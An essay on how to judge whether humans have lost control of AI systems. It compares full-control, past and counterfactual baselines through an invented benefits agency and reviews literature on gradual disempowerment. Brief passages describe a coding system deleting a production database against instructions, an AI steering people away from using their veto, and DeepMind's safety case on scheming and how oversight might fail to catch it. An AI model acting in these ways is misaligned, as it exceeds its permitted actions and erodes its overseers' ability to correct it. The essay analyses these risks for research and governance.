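# Judging whether humans lost control of AI: baselines and feasibility

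## What loss of control means and why it needs a baseline

AI researchers and lawmakers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. The worry is older than the computer. An early version appears in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, though its machines never take over. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he mentioned the subject, in a piece published after his death. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, which counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report.

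To say that people lost control is to compare the control they have with some other amount, called the baseline. Suppose a shop earned less this year than last. If the other shops on its street did far worse, it may still have done better than its owner could reasonably have expected. If she made a mistake that reduced December sales, it also did worse than it could have. These comparisons are all fair, but they give different answers. The main definitions of loss of control do not specify which baseline to use.

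### Controlling a system and controlling outcomes

Control of a system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a particular AI system. Control of outcomes is people's ability to set goals for their world and reliably achieve them, whether or not they direct each AI system. People can have one without the other. An airline passenger who wants to go to Lisbon can get there without controlling the plane. A hospital manager may be able to switch off the scheduling software at any time but still be unable to get patients seen on time.

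Most writing on AI risk is about control of systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from outcomes instead, and criticizes even lengthy work on loss of control for not first establishing what control is. It defines being in control as being able to choose "plausibly attainable goals", excluding anything that would happen anyway, and then reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any one of several such states. By this definition, nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, because physics forbids it. A lottery winner was not in control of winning, because she got what she wanted by luck, which is not reliable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does.

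Chin and colleagues think this kind of control has four requirements, which they illustrate largely with a delivery company. The company must be able to set goals and change them, for instance when bad weather closes a road. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with the range of situations it faces, which they call requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A heating system that copes with a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks it. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit well enough with the goals of the whole. If a driver steals the truck and its contents, the company lacks control even though the driver has it.

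Control always belongs to somebody, at some level, so one party can lose it while another keeps it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Anyone could still switch off the chatbot that produced it, but the courts have become worse at their job. Under so broad a definition, loss of control is not new, and Chin and colleagues accept this, writing that the potential for it has existed for a long time.

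### Oversight and control

Oversight means observing and judging an AI system's behavior well enough to know when to intervene. Regulations and standards often fail to distinguish it from control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on the management literature to separate the two, largely by timing. In this scheme, control is operational. It acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failure, for example through a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure, or a person who has to approve each action. Oversight either comes after the event or takes place at the level of management and policy. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Examples include audits of past decisions, liability for harm, and the right to appeal to a human against an automated judgment. The paper also classes red-teaming, which is attacking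 a system before release to find its weaknesses, as oversight.

Control and oversight can each exist without the other. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to watch, but engineers control it through limits they built in beforehand. An auditor who reads a system's logs a month later oversees it without controlling it. Oversight meant to prevent harm does need control, because an alarm about strange behaviour is of little use to an operator who has nothing to switch off. Control in turn needs oversight wherever designers cannot specify every limit in advance, because someone then has to judge, while the system runs, what it may do.

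Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that this judging often fails. It depends on people being able to detect a failure. Their example is AI that changes the code of a complex program. People can test the result, but they cannot meaningfully oversee the changes in real time, since even the program's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Some organisations put a human in the loop only to meet a formal requirement. Manheim and Homewood also argue that methods that work purely after the fact are not enough to prevent loss of control.

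Their distinction is a little vague. An inspector at the end of an automated production line might be overseeing the line or might be one component of a larger process that the factory controls, and Manheim and Homewood accept that management decides which description to use. For judging a loss of control, it may matter more whether the inspector can change a result, which requires being able to see that something is wrong and act in time.

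### What the definitions leave open

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has one of the most widely backed definitions of loss of control. The 2025 edition defined it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changed the ending to say that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* quotes and adopts this version. The new wording settles a question that Stix and colleagues had raised about the old one, by including situations that people could reverse only at enormous cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, kept the older phrase. It applies the phrase both where people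 passively cede control and where AI systems actively undermine it, and adds that control could be lost gradually as AI systems gather economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Both wordings define loss of control by how hard it is to regain, but they don't specify how much control people must regain. The standard could be the control people had a year earlier, just enough to avert a disaster, or full control. A recovery that is easy by one of these standards may be infeasible by another.

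The European Union's definition is wider and covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control is arguably already happening under this definition, citing a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU definition would cover this case because the user had failed to direct the system reliably, but the Safety Report's 2025 definition would not, because control was easy to regain.

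"Losing" is ambiguous here because it implies a comparison with an earlier state without specifying which one. Suppose a new model ignores one instruction in twenty from the day of its release. Nobody has lost the ability to direct that model reliably, because nobody ever had it. But if the model it replaced ignored one instruction in a hundred, people have lost some reliability compared with the older model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly describes developers as "no longer able" to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which implies a comparison with the past but specifies no date.

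The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, comes closer to naming a baseline. Its definition, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes, includes the operator's inability to "revert the system to a previous safe state". But this refers to an earlier state of the system. An operator might restore last month's version of a model and still have less control than last month, if the staff who knew how to check its work have left. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead compares a system's behaviour with the instructions, rules and goals of the people who designed or operate it. Its baseline is therefore what those people intended, which they may never have had the means to enforce.

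Several of these works treat loss of control as a matter of degree. *Signals in the Noise* points out that a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. This makes the choice of baseline more important, because a slow decline can be hard to see from one year to the next but look like a collapse over ten years.

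Stix and colleagues have worked out the grades in most detail. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed these by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three grades came out of this:

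- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction.

They set the upper limit of deviation, the lowest grade, using a US government threshold for events of national importance, about $1.4 billion after inflation. All 12 of their scenarios cost at least $30 billion, so none is an example of that grade. They also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so the two scales always match. They concede that economic impact may not be a perfect stand-in.

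The limitation that matters here is that these grades rank the harm that follows once control is lost. A damage estimate compares the economy with one in which the disaster never happened, so its baseline measures wealth, not how much control people had beforehand or could have kept. If people handed every important decision to AI systems that made those decisions well, the damage might be close to zero. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain.

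Chin and colleagues come closest to providing a baseline, because "plausibly attainable" already rules out what nobody could have managed. But in their account, what counts as plausible depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. They note that sending a person to the moon was not a plausible goal for most of history but had become one by the middle of the twentieth century. Goals can presumably stop being plausible too. If AI took over an industry so thoroughly that its former managers no longer saw running it themselves as a realistic aim, they would have lost nothing judged by the goals that are plausible now, but a great deal judged by those of ten years earlier. Chin and colleagues could answer that swapping good goals for worse ones also counts as a failure of control. That seems right, but calling the new goals worse still requires comparing them with the old ones.

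### Four baselines and an invented example

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses AI to decide on people's payments. Every day, 100 of these decisions are consequential, such as cutting off somebody's income or opening a fraud inquiry. In January the agency replaced its old AI system with a faster one, and a parliamentary committee wants to know whether the agency lost control as a result. The committee finds that staff can inspect and reverse 40 of the 100 decisions in time.

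The committee could compare that 40 with any of the following.

- The *full-control baseline* is complete human control, whether or not anyone could attain it. Here it is 100. (Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has absolute control, but one can still measure the distance.)
- The *past baseline* is the control people had at an earlier date. A year before, staff could inspect and reverse 60 decisions.
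- The *default counterfactual* is the control people would have had if the event in question had not happened and everyone else had acted as they were going to. Experienced caseworkers were retiring anyway, and under the old system the count would have slipped to 50.
- The *feasible counterfactual* is the most control people could realistically have secured by acting differently. Had the agency trained more reviewers and brought the new system in by stages, it could have reached 70.

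The loss is the baseline minus actual control, and a negative result is a gain. The last column of the table shows the result if the committee's count had been 65.

| Baseline | Level | Result if actual control is 40 | Result if actual control is 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | 100 | loss of 60 | loss of 35 |
| Past | 60 | loss of 20 | gain of 5 |
| Default counterfactual | 50 | loss of 10 | gain of 15 |
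| Feasible counterfactual | 70 | loss of 30 | loss of 5 |

With actual control at 40, there is a loss on every baseline, and the dispute is about its size. Humans control 20 fewer decisions than they did the year before. Retirements would have taken 10 of those anyway, and the new system accounts for the other 10. A minister defending the purchase will quote the 10 lost to the system, while her opponent will quote the 30 that a better plan would have saved, and both figures are accurate.

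At 65, whether there was a loss at all would depend on the baseline. Staff would be able to reverse more decisions than they could a year ago, and more than they could have under the old system, but they would still be 5 short of what the agency could have achieved and 35 short of full control.

Now suppose the count is 40 again, but it would have fallen to 40 even without the new system, and nobody could have kept it higher. The default and the feasible counterfactual are then both 40, so the loss is 20 against the past and zero against either counterfactual. Staff clearly have less control than before, but they would have had no more if the agency had chosen differently. Whether to call this losing control is partly a matter of wording. It is a factual question whether anyone could have kept the count above 40, and that is usually much harder to establish for a real agency than in this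 invented example.

A single score also doesn't show who has control, or over what. Perhaps only the company that supplied the software can reverse those 40 decisions, and the agency's caseworkers cannot. The 40 might concern small overpayments while the other 60 decide whether people can pay their rent. The count leaves out both decisions that staff don't understand and decisions that they understand but have no power to undo, though clearer explanations would help only with the first kind. The count measures control of the system rather than outcomes, such as whether people receive the money that parliament meant them to have. Outcomes could get worse even as the count went up, if staff used their new powers to overturn good decisions.

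## Measuring loss against full human control

For the benefits agency, full control meant control over all 100 of a day's consequential decisions. Most AI systems have no such count, so anyone who wants to compare against full control first has to define it.

### What complete control would consist of

Roman Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes four types of control by how a machine handles an order, using the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

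- *Explicit control*: the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the words almost literally.
- *Implicit control*: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- *Aligned control*: the car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- *Delegated control*: the car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

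It isn't obvious which of these is complete control. Under explicit control, the passenger has the most command over the car but may die in a pile-up, so a person can have a lot of control over the system and very little over outcomes. Yampolskiy thinks no arrangement provides both control and safety, because people can give contradictory or malicious orders, and they are no longer in charge of a machine that decides for itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that no machine can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders," so even perfect obedience has a limit. Complete control is still possible in some cases. Yampolskiy's example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which he considers fully controllable because people can verify its source code.

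Of these four types, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* counts only failures of implicit or aligned control as a loss of control. It sets the other two aside because they raise different safety problems. This scope is reasonable for a study of AI systems that resist their developers, but it excludes a company that has handed all its decisions to AI and never intervenes, even though the humans there are far from full control.

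*Control Inversion* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives a different list of five properties required for meaningful human control: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioral boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. People must be able to understand what the system is doing, change its goals, set limits that it stays within, reverse its decisions, and turn it off in a crisis. Aguirre argues that people could not have this kind of control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are, so he deliberately uses a standard that he expects them to miss.

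Yampolskiy's types describe who makes the day-to-day decisions, while Aguirre's properties describe what people could do if they wanted to step in. A car that heads for the gym on its own initiative could still have all five properties if the passenger can see where it is going and why, and can tell it to turn around. A car that always guesses correctly about rest stops might have none of them. Aguirre stresses this difference and complains that people often conflate control with alignment, which roughly means an AI system wanting what people want. His list is the more useful baseline because good guesses don't count as control under it.

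In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm gives five dimensions of control that partly overlap with Aguirre's. They include whether people can monitor the system and whether it follows their values or instructions, which Aguirre would call alignment. For Nyholm, someone has maximum control when they personally have every dimension in full and keep it in the widest possible range of circumstances. A skilled driver, for example, can control a car in bad weather as well as good. Developers who can control an AI system in the laboratory may lose that control once it is deployed.

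### The case for comparing with complete control

The main attraction of this standard is that it doesn't fall as people get used to having less control, as the feasible counterfactual can. Suppose the agency never trains those extra reviewers, its experienced caseworkers retire, and after ten years the most it could realistically reverse is 30 decisions out of 100. If staff can actually reverse 30, they have lost nothing compared with what was feasible that year. A manager who compares each year with the one before will see only small declines. The agency is still 70 decisions short of full control. Someone could keep comparing with the original year, but they would need the old records and would have to persuade colleagues who never worked that way that the original year still matters.

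It is harder to show whether people get used to having less control over AI, and the evidence is mostly by analogy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) looks at emergency powers, from the Roman dictator to modern constitutions. Even the successful versions tended to expand and become normal once the conditions that kept them in check weakened. The paper predicts something similar if a superintelligent system takes on part of government. The system would visibly do better at one problem after another, and its routine work would gradually displace the human institutions below it. This is plausible, though software that performs well might spread for more ordinary reasons than a Roman dictator's ambitions and supporters.

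Measuring against full human control can also reveal a loss of control that good results hide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how this could happen with an AI system whose goal is human welfare. Such a system has no reason to get rid of people, because that would defeat its goal. But it may have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it, and it can do that without harming anyone. In the extreme case, people formally keep a veto but can never use it. Health and income figures would not reveal the problem, and might even improve. The argument applies only to systems that treat their goal as settled and give no weight to the possibility that a human correction is right. But an official who looked only at outcomes could not tell whether their system was one of these.

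Humans can lose control without anyone intending it. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the company, so that one night's sleep takes up more than two weeks of company time. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic writes that the company then develops well-meaning ways to bypass the executive, because otherwise no work would get done. The executive still has the title and the right to sign things. Comparing the executive's formal powers with last year's would therefore show no loss, but checking Aguirre's five properties would reveal a problem with comprehensibility.

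People can also have the ability to shut an AI system down without having much practical control over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that control can become difficult long before shutdown becomes impossible. People need to see what is happening, trace it to its source, have the authority to act, and be able to interrupt the dangerous part while essential services keep running. A hospital that can't treat patients without its AI system, for example, will probably never switch it off, even though it can. Backup systems can help keep essential services running during a shutdown, but extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to stop.

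The stakes are another argument for requiring full control. Yampolskiy writes that where existential impacts are possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and Aguirre points to the enormous efforts governments have made to control their most powerful weapons. If one failure could be final, controlling 99 decisions in 100 is not very reassuring. This is a good reason to want more control, but a weaker reason to treat complete control as a pass mark, because if every available option fails, people still need to know which one comes closest. The baseline can help them compare the options if they use it as a scale.

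### Shortfall and loss

Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the objection that humans never had control and so can't lose it. Applied to complete control, this is correct as a point about the word "lose". A child born short-sighted hasn't lost any eyesight, even though an optician can measure how far hers falls short of normal.

A *shortfall* is the distance between the control people have and some standard, while a *loss* is a reduction from control they had, or would or could have had. The agency's distance from full control, 60 decisions a day, is strictly a shortfall. Staff were already unable to reverse 40 decisions a day the year before, so only 20 of the 60 are a loss compared with the past.

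The shortfall is still of interest despite the objection. Staff can't correct 60 people's payments in time, so those people depend on the AI system to get their payments right. This is true whether or not the agency could have done better, and they might reasonably want to know it.

The objection does rule out inferring blame directly from the shortfall. A hospital that records every infection its patients catch on the ward is comparing itself with zero. Probably no large hospital will ever reach zero, and it would be unfair to fire the director for missing it, but the count is still worth having. Zero infections is a standard for evaluating the hospital. An instruction to the director has to be something she can do, such as having staff wash their hands more often.

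### Whether an unreachable standard can be correct

Philosophers have long argued about whether a standard can be right if nobody can meet it, mostly in debates about justice and equality. Something can be good without being achievable, and Brennan and Southwood call the claim that desirability implies feasibility "patently false". They treat what people ought to do as a separate question. On the principle they discuss, if nobody can end poverty, then ending it isn't something anyone ought to do, however good it would be. This supports using full control as a standard for evaluation without directly instructing people to achieve it.

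David Estlund goes further and defends unrealistic requirements, not just unrealistic hopes. Discussing Estlund's 2020 book, Nicholas Southwood calls a theory of justice "wildly unrealistic" if people will almost certainly never meet its demands because they are firmly disposed not to do some of what that would take. Estlund thinks this alone doesn't make the theory wrong. On his view, if people are too selfish ever to share fairly, their selfishness doesn't change what a fair share is.

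Estlund's argument only partly supports the full-control baseline, because it is about people who are unwilling to do something. Part of the shortfall in control of AI may be of this kind, as when the agency could hire reviewers but prefers not to pay for them. Another part may come from limits on what humans can understand or how fast they can read, which goodwill would not remove. Aguirre thinks this part is decisive for superintelligence. For this part, a defender of full control can claim only that it would be good to have.

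Southwood also doubts the compromise that feasibility limits what people ought to do overall but not what they ought to do as a matter of justice. On this view, "France ought to ensure perfect equality of opportunity" could be correct as a claim about justice even if France can't do it. *Feasibility as a Constraint on 'Ought All-Things-Considered'* (2019) argues that, given an attractive view of how the two kinds of "ought" are related, the compromise leads to an implausible picture of how feasibility and desirability are related. If this is right, it is a problem for anyone who says that justice requires complete human control of AI even where that is impossible. It doesn't affect a report that staff can reverse 40 decisions out of 100, because that report makes no claim about what ought to be done.

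Guillery's *The Concept of Feasibility* questions whether "infeasible" has a single meaning. Guillery thinks a sensible reply to the claim that something can't be done is "holding fixed what?" The example is a minor party that wants participatory democracy. If public opinion and the electoral system stay as they are, the party can't get there by building a coalition in parliament, and it may have no duty to try. But that doesn't show that it should stop campaigning to change public opinion. Similarly, complete control of the agency's decisions may be infeasible with this year's budget and staff, but feasible if parliament is willing to fund slower decision-making. Calling complete control unattainable therefore settles very little unless we say what is being held fixed.

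Guillery adds that people might have a duty to pursue something infeasible, such as eradicating global poverty, but only if getting closer to it is both possible and desirable. Getting closer to full human control isn't always desirable. If the agency had a human sign off on every decision, with only a few seconds for each, the reviewer would approve nearly everything, and the main effect would be that people wait longer for their money.

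### Whether complete control is always good

Even if complete control were attainable, people might not want it. Nyholm thinks writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, tend to assume that more control is better. In the rest of life, whether control is good depends on who is controlling what. Self-control is usually admirable, and many philosophers think it is good in itself. Controlling another adult is usually wrong, and slavery is the extreme case.

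Nyholm argues that when an organisation uses AI to pursue its own goals, the system can be a kind of extension of the organisation, and keeping it under control is then a form of self-control. A military unit that loses control of its own AI weapons, for example, shows a lack of discipline as well as creating a danger. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons in the full moral sense, but he still finds it troubling to want complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being, because this represents one person controlling another. Giving up control might be dangerous, however, so he calls this a control dilemma. His preferred solution is not to build humanoid robots without a very strong reason.

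Chin and colleagues summarise Vacek's (2023) reply as the view that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Vacek argues that people don't want complete control of AI, since a system whose every action they had to determine would have few of the advantages that made it worth building. Similarly, even a jealous partner who wants to decide what someone wears doesn't want to decide how often they blink. Vacek also denies that controlling another person is always wrong. An employer may check that employees are doing their jobs properly, though not what religion they follow, and parents are supposed to exercise a good deal of control over small children. Vacek leaves open whether a humanlike robot might be more like an employee than a slave.

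Vacek seems right that considerable control is a better goal than complete control, but it would make an awkward baseline. Vacek defines it only as control that is extensive and robust enough for the context, and people who disagree about an AI system will tend to disagree about what is enough. Complete control has the advantage of being a fixed end of the scale. We can measure from it without wanting to achieve it, just as we can measure temperature from absolute zero.

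A defender of full control might also answer Nyholm by distinguishing between having a power and using it. All five of Aguirre's properties are abilities, and people can have an emergency shutdown for years without using it. This answer works for benefits software but less well for anything that might be a person, because a slave whose owner never gives an order is still a slave. For such systems, part of the shortfall from full control may be welcome.

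### What the measurement can and can't tell people

A single measurement of the shortfall says how much people can't correct at the moment. Two measurements also show a change, but for this the full-control baseline turns out to add nothing. Let *F* be full control, *A₀* the control people had last year and *A₁* the control they have now. The growth in the shortfall is

(*F* − *A₁*) − (*F* − *A₀*) = *A₀* − *A₁*,

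which is just the loss compared with the past. Full control cancels out.

That only works if *F* stays the same, and with AI it often won't. Suppose that a year later the agency's system makes 1,000 consequential decisions a day, and staff can reverse 200 of them. That is five times as many as before, but the shortfall has grown from 60 to 800, and the share they can reverse has fallen from 40% to 20%. Whether anyone has lost control depends on where the extra 900 decisions came from. If caseworkers used to make them by hand, people have given up a lot of control. If they are new, perhaps because the system now rechecks every claim each morning, the shortfall has grown mostly because there is more to control.

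Aguirre's five properties are also hard to combine into one score. Two systems could each have four of the five, even though people can't shut down the first and don't understand the second. Which is worse depends on what could go wrong and how quickly, so reporting the five results separately would be more informative than reporting a total.

Nyholm's maximum also favours concentrating control, because it requires the same party to hold every dimension of control. A minister who could personally understand, redirect and stop the agency's system would come closer to that maximum than courts, auditors and caseworkers who each had some of those powers. Many people would say that the public had more control when the powers were divided. Yampolskiy makes a related point about access when he writes that "you are not controlling it" if a random user can control an AI system.

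The shortfall also doesn't show whether anyone is responsible for it. Suppose two agencies are both 60 short of full control because their staff can reverse only 40 decisions out of 100. One could reverse 90 until last spring, when it closed its appeals office to save money. The other has never managed more than 40, despite spending everything it could to reach that level.

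## Measuring loss against the past, and the claim that humans never had control

The past baseline distinguishes those two agencies. The one that closed its appeals office has lost control of 50 decisions a day, because its staff could once reverse 90 and can now reverse only 40. The other has lost none. The calculation needs a past count and a current one, but no agreement on how many decisions staff ought to control.

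Measuring loss against the past is close to what people ordinarily mean by losing something. Someone who has lost her keys once had them. So wherever people had some control at the earlier date, the objection that they can't lose what they never had doesn't apply.

The past is also easier to observe than the alternatives. The agency can check its logs to see which decisions staff reversed last year, and it can ask the people who reversed them. The alternatives require someone to estimate how many decisions staff would have reversed under the old system, or could have reversed after better training, and political opponents may dispute those estimates for years.

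*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale for people's effective influence, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A fall on this scale is a loss, but the paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way of ever regaining their influence. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a while, is not enough. A comparison with the past can show that people lost influence, but not that they will never get it back.

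### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the past baseline to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. AI would take over one role after another until people no longer mattered much to how society runs.

Their argument starts from the present, in which they think these systems are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning they broadly produce what people want. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The other reason is that these systems need people. A government that depends on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and even a dictator needs guards. Companies need customers, who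 mostly get their money from working. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than deliberate action to keep society working for people. People easily overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could remove that dependence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and a firm that insists on human managers may lose out to competitors that don't. Each change also makes the others harder to resist. For example, voters may want laws to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them may have become rich enough to shape both the laws and public opinion.

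Some of this is measurable. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour had stayed at around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending was around 70%. If AI takes over most work, the labour share should fall towards zero. The labour share is only a rough guide to control, though, because people living on investments or a basic income could still direct a lot of spending.

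Kulveit and colleagues use *relative disempowerment* to describe a future in which people stay wealthy and may even get richer, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could also happen in culture. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and a wider audience than before, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole might flourish in the same way while having less and less effect on what most of the world reads, watches and believes.

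Suppose an economy grows from 100 units of spending a year to 1,000, while the part that people direct rises from 90 to 200. As with the agency whose system came to make ten times as many decisions, the amount people direct has grown, but their share has fallen, here from 90% to 20%. Whether they have lost control depends on what they want. Someone who wants bread and a warm house is better off with 200. Someone who wants to stop a data centre from buying the fields around her village is probably worse off, because she is bidding against the 800 units that people don't direct. So even after choosing a past date, we have to decide whether to compare amounts or shares.

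*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios like this one, quotes a similar forecast by Krook (2025) of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy. There is disagreement about how much autonomy people have at the start of such a decline. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that present systems satisfy everyone or are just. Gilens and Page are more pessimistic. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), they looked at 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002 and found that citizens generally lost when most of them disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

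If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary Americans have less influence to lose than "fairly aligned" suggests, but they could still lose what they have. On a scale of influence, a fall from 30 to 10 is as large as a fall from 60 to 40, and it leaves people worse off. A low starting point may matter more for how fast influence declines, because institutions that already ignore most citizens are unlikely to respond when those citizens complain about losing influence.

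### The choice of date and the causes of the change

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future with roughly the present, and other dates would give other answers. A critic of the benefits agency might choose as the baseline the years before it bought any software, when caseworkers made every decision by hand, while a supporter would prefer the week before the latest system arrived. Over longer periods, it also matters whose control we count. In 1900, almost no country let women vote in national elections, so a comparison between governments then and now could show a loss for the few men who used to run them and a gain for nearly everyone else. A single score for humanity would hide these differences, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its scale doesn't settle how influence is distributed.

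No baseline date is neutral, but some suit a question better than others. A committee judging one purchase should probably use the months just before it, while a committee judging a slow decline needs to go back a decade or more. It helps to choose the date before looking at the figures, and to give the result for other dates as well.

The past baseline can also make AI look responsible for changes it didn't cause. The US National Center for Education Statistics reported in 2024 that 28% of American adults were at or below the first level of its literacy scale in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. People who struggle with long documents will find it harder to challenge an automated decision about their benefits, so the decline probably reduces their control. But hardly anyone had used an AI chatbot before the end of 2022, so chatbots probably didn't cause much of the decline. A comparison between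 2017 and now would still include all of it.

Even without AI, retirements would have caused half of the benefits agency's loss, but no one could tell that from its logs alone. Blaming AI for a loss therefore still requires imagining what would have happened without AI.

### Borrowing a past from human employees

Some systems have no earlier period to compare against. When a company first lets an AI agent work on the company's code, no record exists of how well people have controlled such an agent. The company can try to use its experience with the people who did similar work as a baseline instead.

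In 2025, Google DeepMind used past oversight of employees as a baseline in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that oversight of employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need to match the most skilled humans at hiding its actions before it could cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of stealth and on tests of whether it understood its own situation well enough to scheme. DeepMind concluded that the model almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm this way.

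Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that DeepMind asserted this human benchmark without demonstrating it. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph. They call the comparison an intuitive analogy that depends on three unproven premises:

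- Ordinary oversight really has prevented severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees.
- AI systems are similar enough to people for the comparison to hold.

The reviewers offer counterexamples to the claim about history. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's hidden bets cost billions of euros.

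These examples vary in strength. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which starts at $1 billion when measured in money. CrowdStrike's meets the threshold, but it was an accident, and DeepMind's remark about history concerned sabotage. The accident still contradicts the safety case's broader claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Société Générale's loss is closest to what DeepMind had in mind, because the trader was deceiving his employer. Even there, the reviewers blame a failure of oversight and say that causing the loss did not require the stealth of the most skilled humans.

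A separate problem is that the human record may not carry over to AI. AI agents can work faster than employees and produce more than anyone can realistically review. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once, which a department of people is less likely to do. DeepMind listed several such difficulties, including that companies might oversee AI less strictly to save money, but didn't resolve them. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, for which a plausible analogy might be good enough.

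To use human employees as a baseline for AI agents, a company would need records of how often its oversight caught employees' sabotage and serious mistakes. It could then test the same oversight on AI agents working at their normal speed and volume. Even good records would leave out sabotage that nobody discovered, so the past is sometimes harder to observe than it appears from the agency's logs.

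### Changes that nobody chose

People did have some control over benefit decisions and company code. Writers on AI risk often make the larger claim that humanity could lose control of its future, but it is doubtful that humanity ever had that control. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states, widespread slavery and new diseases should follow. Nobody planned the modern world either, and few people who lived through its arrival understood what was happening. As long as societies compete hard with one another or change largely by chance, no generation can choose how people will live many generations later, so AI cannot take that power away from us.

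Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains how agriculture could spread without anybody wanting it to. Farming produces more food than foraging from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when groups fought over land. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi thinks it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it. Assadi presents this account as plausible rather than settled.

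Assadi calls a repeat of this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen". A future counts as evolutionary, even if it is good, when it differs persistently and significantly from what the world's dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, had they been able to. Deliberately set up elections and markets don't make a future evolutionary just because they involve competition. A compromise that those actors would have accepted doesn't make it evolutionary either, even if nobody is fully satisfied.

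Digital minds could copy and modify themselves to get work. Over time they might enjoy their work more, or become more afraid of doing it badly, and lose traits that don't help them get work. If such minds also made most of the world's decisions, the world could end up serving goals that nobody had when the process began.

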